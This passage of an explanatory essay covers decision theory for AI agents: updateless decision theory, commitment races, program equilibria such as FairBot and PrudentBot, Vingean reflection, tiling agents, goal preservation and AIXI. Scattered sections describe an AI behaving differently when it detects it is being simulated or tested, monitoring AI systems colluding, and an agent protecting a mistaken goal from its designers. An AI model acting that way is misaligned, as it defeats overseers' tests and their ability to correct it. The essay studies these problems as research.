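Counterfactual mugging has the same gap. The AI should pay if $10,000 times its starting probability for tails is greater than $100 times its starting probability for heads, which requires a probability for tails above about 1 per cent. An AI that starts with even odds pays, but an AI refuses if its programmer had already seen the coin land heads and built that into its starting beliefs. Shared evidence usually brings the beliefs of agents that update closer together, so a poor starting point matters less over time, whereas two updateless agents can see the same evidence for years and still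 disagree about whether to pay.

A commenter on Dai's post suggested that an AI should choose from its creator's point of view. For any input, the AI would return the output its creator would have listed as best in a table of every possible input. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. Such an AI would pay Omega, because its creator would have expected to gain from this when writing the program. But in a single prisoner's dilemma against another AI, with neither able to read the other's code, it would defect if its creator would have defected. So the point of view from which a policy is chosen can affect whether AI systems cooperate as well as how they bet.

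### What the earlier self can't know

Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Even a small problem has an enormous number of policies. Ten yes-or-no observations can come out in 1,024 ways, and with two actions available after each outcome, there are 2^1024 policies, a number with 309 digits. A clever search might not have to list them all, but possibilities that the earlier self never thought of are harder to deal with. An agent smaller than its world has to come up with new hypotheses over time, and a plan made before it had them may give it no useful guidance about them. Dai suggested that an agent should by default consider every mathematical structure, which would leave nothing out but is far more than any real agent could examine.

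Uncertainty about mathematics makes it unclear what "before" means. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An AI that hasn't calculated the digit gives even and odd a probability of 1/2 each, so paying looks like the better policy. The AI then calculates the digit, which turns out to be even. Unlike a coin, which could have landed tails, the digit could never have been odd, so the AI would be paying for the sake of an impossible case.

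To pay, the AI would have to judge policies by what it believed before the calculation. But it also needs mathematics to work out what each policy would lead to, including what Omega would predict. If it uses very early beliefs, it knows too little to compare the policies, but if it uses later ones, it may already know the digit. Logical induction, which revises its probabilities for mathematical statements day by day, doesn't determine which day's probabilities the AI should use.

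Dai left this part of the theory open. His algorithm relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he didn't specify, and he described the algorithm's use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder. Ten years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed "logical updatelessness" as an open problem. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski claimed only that UDT is well defined and optimal for single-player games, and said that this claim didn't cover logical uncertainty or games with several players.

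### Commitment races

When several players can each gain by choosing a policy in advance, they may race to commit first. Suppose two AI systems must divide 100 units of some resource, and both get nothing if they fight. The first commits to fighting unless it gets 99 units. If the second learns of this before choosing its own policy, its best response is to accept 1 unit.

An updateless AI might instead have a policy of fighting whenever it is offered less than 50 units. A rival that predicted this would ask for only 50. But that gives the rival a reason to commit before making any prediction, since the prediction could only lead it to ask for less. If both systems reason this way, each demands 99 without predicting what the other will do, and they fight.

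UDT doesn't settle what either AI should do, because the best policy for each depends on the other's policy. If an AI waits to learn more about the other, the other may commit first. It can avoid that by committing early, but then it must choose a policy knowing very little about the other AI, including whether that AI has already committed.

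## Agents that read each other's source code

An AI that can read a rival's program can see what the rival has committed to. It can also commit to cooperating only if the rival will cooperate too. Game theorists study this with program games, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs an action for the player who submitted it.

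Most of the work uses a prisoner's dilemma, here with these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player cooperates | 2 each | Player 0, other 3 |
| Player defects | Player 3, other 0 | 1 each |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the players choose actions directly, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only her own.

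### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. He started from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His example program compares its own file with the opponent's, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. Others had described the same program in the 1980s, and it is now often called CliqueBot.

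If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 2 each. If one submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects, so the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, and they cooperate even though they play the game only once.

The same method supports many other outcomes. Suppose both players submit a file under which player A always cooperates, player B cooperates 60 per cent of the time, and each defects if the other's file is different. A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average and B gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. This is unfair to A, but she would get at most 1 by submitting a different file, because B would then defect. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium exists for every achievable outcome that gives each player at least what she could secure if the others set out to punish her. In this game that amount is 1, which a player can always get by defecting. Mutual defection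 is also still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

CliqueBot is also very fragile. If one player adds a comment to her file, the two programs defect against each other, although the comment doesn't change what the program does. The same happens if one player writes in Python and the other in C++, or if one writes the same rule in reverse order, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". The players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

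Programs that compare text more loosely are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained the words they were looking for and defected anyway.

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy its action, but if both players submit a program like this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever finishes.

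### FairBot

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), which grew out of a MIRI workshop, describes programs that prove things about their opponent instead of running it. The program FairBot cooperates if there is a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

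When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the programs. Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate. The theorem states that if a system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to find this argument, in an unpublished draft.

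Suppose the two FairBots have different code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable, so □B → A. Similarly, □A → B. Arithmetic can prove both, since they only describe what the programs do.
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are then both true.
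4. So a proof of "A and B" would make "A and B" true. Arithmetic can prove this too, because steps 2 and 3 use nothing else.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, here leads two agents to cooperate, which benefits them both. In both cases, a proof about what an agent will do makes its own conclusion true. The result therefore depends on what the programs try to prove. Oesterheld pointed out on the AXRP podcast that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, the same argument shows that they both defect.

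The proof does not use the text of the programs, so FairBots written in different languages cooperate. They can also use different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. Two FairBots are in equilibrium because no player can get a payoff of 3 against an unexploitable program, so switching programs cannot get her more than the 2 she already has.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would defect against CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot.

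A program that considers only how its opponent treats it can't cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. It also has to check how its opponent treats another program. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot cooperates with every program, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

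PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if ordinary arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot rules this out by using arithmetic with its consistency added as an axiom.

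| Opponent | FairBot's action | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's action | PrudentBot's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | 2 | Defect | 3 |
| DefectBot | Defect | 1 | Defect | 1 |
| FairBot | Cooperate | 2 | Cooperate | 2 |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | 2 | Cooperate | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues argue that defecting against CooperateBot need not mean taking advantage of someone trusting, because many things that fit CooperateBot's description aren't agents at all. In their deliberately silly example, a person with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, but she has no reason to repay it by infecting her friends.

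The case is different if a strategic opponent submitted CooperateBot. In his AXRP interview, Oesterheld raises the possibility that the opponent picks at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. Suppose the opponent submits CooperateBot one time in four. PrudentBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from the other program, averaging 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. FairBot gets 2 from either. PrudentBot does better on average only if the opponent submits CooperateBot more than half the time.

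No program does best against every opponent, just as no decision rule does best in every game. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. They don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they couldn't find a satisfactory definition of "best" that excludes such opponents.

### Proof searches that end

FairBot as defined can't run on a computer. Before defecting, it would have to establish that there is no proof of any length that its opponent cooperates, and there are infinitely many candidate proofs. A usable version has to stop searching at some point, and it isn't obvious that agents with this limit would still cooperate.

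Critch (2016; revised journal version 2019) studied a version of FairBot that cooperates if it finds a proof shorter than k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves that two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. None of them at first gave the right answer for a valid reason, and most expected each program to search up to its limit and then defect.

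The two programs cooperate if k is large enough, which Critch showed by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The proof that they cooperate has to include k, but writing a large k takes far fewer than k characters; a billion takes only 30 binary digits. As k grows, the limit therefore grows much faster than the length of the proof, and beyond some point the proof fits within it. The programs needn't be the same or have the same limit. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and must allow longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

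This shows only that the search eventually ends. In a language with 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, so no computer could check them all. A practical program would need a much better way to find the proof.

Critch thinks these programs also pose a problem for causal decision theory (CDT). Suppose two FairBots run on separate computers and print their answers at the same moment. Each has already finished its proof about the other, so printing "defect" would not affect the other's answer and would seem to earn 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, since FairBot cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with it. But players who follow CDT can cooperate by submitting FairBot if they choose their programs before the programs read each other, because each player's choice then affects what the opponent's program does.

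### Simulation that stops at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) returned to the idea of simulating the opponent and found a simple way to stop the infinite loop. With some small probability ε, his program cooperates regardless of its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two of these programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But each program in the chain has a chance ε of stopping there. The probability that the chain reaches n simulations is

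(1 − ε)^n

which gets as close to zero as we like when n is large enough. So the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.01, its average length is 0.99/0.01 = 99 simulations, and it reaches 500 less than 1 per cent of the time. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one simulating it copies that, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate, even though each program cooperates blindly only one time in a hundred.

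To see why a player wouldn't switch to something less cooperative, suppose that her program cooperates with probability p. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, her average payoff is

1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p

This rises with p as long as ε is below one half, so she does best by always cooperating. With ε at 0.01, she gets 2 by always cooperating and 1.02 by always defecting. Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable, since it gets only 0.99 against DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the simulations longer.

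Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The program's blind cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's cooperation in the first round. He also shows that other strategies that respond only to the last move can be turned into programs in the same way, including in other two-player games.

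Programs that simulate their opponents can also cooperate with programs that search for proofs, as Oesterheld discusses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). For example, one proof-searching program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove against Oesterheld's simulating program, which either cooperates blindly or copies the action it sees in its simulation. Both programs therefore cooperate.

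With three players and a small ε, the simulations can multiply without end, because each program has two others to simulate and each simulation therefore starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give the programs a shared source of random numbers, which lets all the simulations at the same depth stop together. Simulating programs can then support the same wide range of outcomes that Tennenholtz found for programs that compare text, which they can't do without shared randomness.

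### Whether AI systems could meet the conditions

All of these results assume that each program sees the code the other actually runs. Tennenholtz's players submit their programs to one shared computer in an agreed language. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code "notably artificial" and say their theorems show that this sort of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

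Some organisations might choose to publish their code. Oesterheld's example is a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and shows them the program so that they can respond to it. Competing traders, however, have good reason to keep their programs secret, because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. A company that published its code would still have to convince others that it was running that code, with no hidden instructions. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain, come closer to being both open and verifiable. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that those on the Ethereum blockchain can read each other's code.

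Access to the code may not be enough for a program that relies on proofs. A large neural network is a file of numbers, and Cooper and colleagues think it may be difficult or impossible to prove what such a network will do. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, interprets the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other system, but he doesn't know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs that fall short of proof.

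Simulating a network doesn't require understanding it, but the network must behave in the simulation as it would in the real interaction. A program in these games is a fixed rule whose only relevant input is the other program's code. A real AI system also receives messages and other data, and if the system can tell from these whether it is being simulated, it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in reality. Its opponent may also lack information that the system will use to decide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players with private information, using programs that can disclose that information under certain conditions.

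The players also need to aim for the same outcome. This is easy in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is the obvious target. But suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of a resource or fight over it, and each submits a program that makes peace only if it can prove that it will get at least 60. Neither proof exists, so they fight, even though each can read the other's code. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems, but they leave open how to resolve them. Reading code doesn't end the race to commit, either, because a player who publishes a finished program before the other writes one can still demand almost everything.

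### Similarity in place of source code

Two developers who refuse to exchange code may still have evidence of how alike their AI systems are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues study games in which each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are. A program might cooperate whenever that number is high enough. CliqueBot is an extreme case because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

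Whether this works depends on how well the measure picks out defectors. As an invented example, suppose that both players submit a program that cooperates when a noisy test reports "similar". If each program gets that result 90 per cent of the time, each player gets 1 + 2 × 0.9 − 0.9 = 1.9 on average. If one player switches to a program that always defects, and the other program then gets "similar" only 30 per cent of the time, the defector averages 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so she does better not to switch. But if the other program still got "similar" half the time, she would average 2 by defecting, and cooperation would break down.

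The score also has to measure the right kind of similarity. Two AI systems could share almost all their code and differ only in an instruction to defect in this game. A test that compared their files would score them as nearly identical, and the system with the extra instruction could exploit the other. Comparing their behaviour in similar games would be more useful, if the developers could do it without either system realising it was being tested.

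Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use a more general model of partial information. Each program receives probabilities for which program its opponent might be. Probabilities that always identify the right program are equivalent to reading its code, while probabilities that don't depend on what the opponent submits give the ordinary game. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, giving the programs more information increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, since AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work could use such information to collude.

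Similarity between agents can lead them to cooperate even if nobody measures it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that AI systems built from the same base model are likely to behave alike, and that an agent can use its own behaviour to predict the others'. Unlike a player who submits FairBot, such an agent cooperates because its choice is evidence about what similar agents will do, as in evidential decision theory (EDT), even if the choice doesn't affect them.

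## Trusting successors and modified versions of oneself

An AI that writes its own successor can read every line of the successor's code and still be unable to predict its choices. If it could predict them all, it would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in a paper that MIRI introduced in *New report* (2015). They use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about future versions of oneself under this restriction.

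*Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky 2016) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know what moves it would make. They ran it because they understood how it searched through possible games, which justified an abstract belief that it was trying to win. An agent deciding whether to think for another minute is in a similar position. It can't know its next thoughts, but it wouldn't keep thinking if it expected them to be aimed at losing.

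Standard methods for maximising expected utility don't fit this restriction. Backward induction, for example, works out the best final decision first and then moves back through the earlier ones, so a planner using it has already solved all the successor's problems when it decides whether to build the successor. Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors.

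### An agent that acts only on proofs

In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the main model of this kind, proposed by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very similar to itself, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

In the simplest version, the agent acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. Suppose it controls the gates of a dam, its goal is for the dam to hold, and it proves things in a formal system T. It is considering a faster successor that would use T in the same way, choosing a gate setting only after proving in T that the setting is safe. The successor looks ideal, but the agent can't approve it:

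1. The agent builds the successor only if T proves that the dam will then hold.
2. From the successor's code, T proves that the successor will choose only settings that T proves safe.
3. The agent doesn't know which setting the successor will choose. So for every setting, it needs to get from "T proves that this setting is safe" to "this setting is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove that this step is valid for a particular setting only if T also proves that the setting is safe.
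5. Some settings aren't safe, such as closing every gate in a flood. If T proves only true statements, it can't prove the step for these settings.
6. The agent therefore has no proof that the dam will hold, and doesn't build the successor.

Checking every setting in advance wouldn't help, so the agent would have to predict the setting the successor will actually choose. Even if the agent has proved that closing every gate would burst the dam, it can't rule out that T also proves the opposite, because ruling that out would require T to prove its own consistency.

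An agent may reject a good successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a toy model in which a program is either offered chocolate or asked whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes too, and so on down the line. Suppose X says yes to chocolate, and accepts another program only if arithmetic proves that the other program is a winner. As long as arithmetic proves only true statements, X is a winner. But X rejects an exact copy of itself. A proof that X is a winner would also show that arithmetic never wrongly certifies a program that refuses chocolate. Arithmetic would then have proved its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

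### Weaker successors and endless postponement

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T1 be arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever arithmetic proves is true, let T2 add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An agent using T100 can trust a successor using T99, which can trust one using T98. But each generation can prove less than the one before, even though the machine is supposed to be improving itself, and after 100 generations the last agent can't approve any successor of this kind.

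Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper includes a way to make the chain endless, called Marcello's Waterfall. According to the workshop summary *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, this method leads to a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button once, on any day. On Monday, it doesn't press the button because it trusts Tuesday's version to make sure the button gets pressed. Tuesday's version trusts Wednesday's in the same way, and no version ever presses it. A deadline would prevent this, but an agent with a deadline needs only a finite chain of successors.

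*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes the same dilemma, in which the strongest ways of restoring self-trust make the agent's reasoning inconsistent and weaker ones can make it procrastinate forever. Two proposals, a modified waterfall and model polymorphism, avoid both problems. Model polymorphism lets the agent trust an exact copy of itself, but only for some of its goals. The MIRI workshop looked for cases where these proposals still fall short.

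In one case, an agent facing a difficult decision sees that an exact copy has already worked through the same decision independently. Under model polymorphism, the agent trusts copies about future decisions but not about the present one, so it has to redo the work instead of saving time by doing what the copy did. In another case, an agent that has run out of memory proves a theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the notebook a week later, it can infer that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true. An agent with a strict safety rule may even want to destroy itself, because it can't prove that it will be safe in the future. Waterfall agents avoid this only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code.

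Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "it is provable that P" as if it were P, without adding P to its beliefs. This solves the notebook problem, but not the copying problem or the original obstacle.

Too much trust is also dangerous. A commenter on the workshop summary imagined a reliable predictor telling an agent that the agent is about to take some action. The agent knows that it takes only safe actions, so it concludes that this one is safe and takes it. The predictor could get the agent to take any action this way. To prevent this, some version of the agent needs to have checked the action directly.

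All these agents act only on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but in 2015 they considered proof-based reasoning the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. Proofs may be more useful for narrower purposes. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system should have to supply a proof with each change it makes to itself, so that engineers can establish properties of the system as it changes. If a fixed program checks these proofs, the system never has to prove that program is trustworthy, because the engineers have already decided to trust the checker. The obstacle would return if the system tried to replace the checker.

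### Probabilities instead of proofs

A person who finds an old proof in her notebook will probably believe it, while allowing a small chance that she made a mistake. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can therefore be very confident in its own conclusions without having to believe everything.

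Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can be certain that this probability is between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but it can't in general be certain of the exact figure. This imprecision avoids the contradictions that exact knowledge of its own probabilities would cause. The system isn't computationally feasible, and it is vulnerable to a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox.

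Logical induction, which models mathematical beliefs as prices in a betting market, offers another kind of self-trust. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Suppose today's market prices a statement on the condition that next year's market will price it above 90 cents. In the long run, that conditional price will be at least about 90 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying now and selling next year.

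But this result is about beliefs, and an agent may trust its successor's beliefs without trusting how it will act on them. In counterfactual mugging, the later agent correctly believes that the coin landed heads and refuses to pay, even though the earlier agent wanted it to pay.

### When an updateless agent would leave itself alone

Demski and colleagues study choices as well as beliefs. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust later versions. They hope to apply the same idea to people trusting AI systems, and to AI systems that are content to let people make their own decisions.

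Their simplest theorem is about the version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses a whole policy at once. One policy for a robot is to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then behave differently. Another is to pretend to use the soldering iron and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, these policies are equally good, so the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself. The theorem depends on a fairness condition of this kind, as does the case for functional decision theory.

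Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one calculation and never has to trust a choice it can't foresee. Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses one response at a time, is more realistic in this respect, but its trouble with coordination can give it a good reason to modify itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and before the second press somebody erases its memory of the first and tells it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to press red on the other occasion with probability q, red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q), so it presses red if q is more than two-thirds. An agent stuck in this way would gain by rewiring its second choice to green.

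To prove that this version tiles, Demski and colleagues assume that such coordination problems don't arise. In their strongest theorem, the agent knows only that its later choice will be whatever maximises expected utility, so it has to reason about its own decision procedure. But it must also expect this unknown choice to be at least as good as the best action it could name now. They compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it almost violates the Vingean principle. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single response and don't trigger further modifications.

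They want to replace these assumptions with a theory of agents that haven't finished thinking. The main difficulty is again choosing which beliefs UDT should start from, since a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. They would like the agent to use what it learns later unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent pays $10 on heads to receive $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent first watches Omega toss it several times. If Omega's prize depends only on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If the prize depends on how often the agent would pay across every series of tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay. Nobody has yet shown how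 to get the same behaviour when the new information comes from thinking instead of observation.

A self-published follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax the strongest assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice can be off by only a small amount, its apparent gain from modifying itself is at most about that amount. Under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But a low average error over many decisions gives little protection against one irreversible rewrite. Demski and colleagues expected a limit of this kind, because an agent that changes itself permanently never finishes observing the consequences.

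### Why a causal agent would rewrite itself

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think. A causal decision theory (CDT) agent that expects to face Newcomblike problems isn't reflectively stable.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite itself on Monday, and will then play Newcomb's problem ten times, each time against a different perfect predictor. Five of the predictors made their predictions on Sunday, using a saved copy of the agent's program, and have already prepared their boxes. The other five will read the agent's program on Tuesday. Rewriting itself to take one box would cause the Tuesday predictors to put in $1,000,000 each, but can't affect the boxes prepared on Sunday. So the agent writes a successor that takes one box if the prediction came after the rewrite, and both boxes if it came before.

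| Agent | Winnings from Sunday's predictors | Winnings from Tuesday's predictors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT agent that can't rewrite itself | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday | $5,000 | $5,000,000 | $5,005,000 |
| Agent that has followed functional decision theory (FDT) from the start | $5,000,000 | $5,000,000 | $10,000,000 |

Sunday's predictors leave box B empty for the second agent because they foresee the rewrite and the successor's choice. For similar reasons, the successor would cooperate with later copies of itself but defect against an agent restored from Sunday's backup. It would also pay a blackmailer who chose his victims on Sunday.

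A causal theorist can reply that none of this is a defect, because the cut-off separates what the agent can influence on Monday from what it can't. Parfit described a man who, to stop a robber's threats from working on him, takes a drug that makes him irrational. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make his actions under its influence rational.

Demski and colleagues take the opposite view, that a decision theory is "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one, although they call this a rather strict condition. Stability can't be enough to make a theory correct, since an agent that refused every modification would be perfectly stable. Whether stability is necessary depends on the earlier disagreement over whether to judge acts or the procedures that produce them. Either way, developers have a practical reason to care about stability, because if they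 give an AI system CDT and it can rewrite itself, their tests of the original may not predict how the successor will treat other agents.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses stability to argue for expected utility, without money pumps. In its model, a leader chooses a successor, who will then face one of several situations. If an available successor would produce the same odds of each outcome as the leader would, a stable leader always picks such a successor. A "consequentialist" leader looks only at the list of odds on offer. The post claims that a leader meets both conditions exactly when it maximises expected utility.

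For example, a leader might toss a fair coin whenever it has to choose between an apple and a banana. In both cases below, the successor faces one of two equally likely situations.

| Case | First candidate's chance of an apple | Second candidate's chance of an apple | Stable choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both situations offer a choice of fruit | 50%: tosses a coin in both | 75%: tosses a coin in one, takes the apple in the other | First |
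| One situation offers a choice, the other gives an apple regardless | 50%: takes the banana when it can choose | 75%: tosses a coin when it can choose | Second |

The leader sees the same odds in both cases, so if it looks only at the odds, it must choose the same way in both. Stability requires different choices, so a leader that looks only at the odds can't be stable.

This argument depends heavily on the leader considering only the odds. A leader that also considered how each candidate behaves could pick the one that tosses coins. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection than it seems to Thornley's proposed agents, which choose at random between trajectories of different lengths. An agent that follows his Caprice Rule isn't a consequentialist in this sense, because its choices depend on earlier offers.

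### Whether an agent would keep its goals

An agent that can edit its decision rule can probably edit its goals too, perhaps to something easier to achieve. Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent agents will generally avoid changing their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions share it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalised this argument and looked for cases where it fails.

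"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) shows that whether an agent would change its own goal depends on how it evaluates its future. Suppose a robot values each room it cleans at 1 and cleans five rooms a day. It could give itself a new goal that awards it 10 a day for doing nothing. If it evaluates that future by the new goal, it will make the change, because 10 a day is more than 5. If it uses its current goal, it will refuse, because it would then clean no rooms.

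| How the robot evaluates the future | Value per day if it keeps its goal | Value per day if it changes its goal | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| By its present goal, without foreseeing that the change will affect its behaviour | 5 | 5 | Is indifferent, so it may change its goal by accident |
| By its present goal, foreseeing how its behaviour will change | 5 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

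Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless, judged by the agent's current goal, only for agents of the kind in the last row. If designers gave such an agent the wrong goal, the same reasoning leads it to protect that goal from them, which is why corrigibility is difficult.

The result also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that the world doesn't respond to the modification. If a neighbour offered to clean 20 rooms a day in exchange for the robot adopting the new goal, the robot in the last row would accept, because 20 clean rooms satisfy its current goal better than five. Like the CDT agent that rewrites itself, the robot has a reason to change because somebody else's behaviour depends on what it becomes.

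## Agents that predict their own actions

A robot that can rewrite its own goals keeps them only if it foresees how changing them would affect its behaviour, so its model of the world has to include itself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learning agent, can't model itself because it can learn only about environments that a computer program could produce, and no program could compute what AIXI does.

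### How AIXI chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. At step k, AIXI sends an action a_k, and the environment returns an observation o_k and a numerical reward r_k. This continues until a final step m. In slightly simplified notation, Demski and Garrabrant give the rule for choosing the action as

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum includes only programs that would produce exactly the past and future observations and rewards being considered, in response to AIXI's actions. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so an extra bit of length halves its weight. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The other sums average over what the environment might send back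 at each step, and each "max" represents the assumption that AIXI will then take the best action available. The "arg max" picks the action that leads to the highest total.

Suppose one step remains and only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, a lever gives a reward of 1 and a button gives nothing. Under the longer one, the lever gives nothing and the button gives a reward of 3. The expected reward is 0.8 for the lever and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the button, so AIXI pulls the lever.

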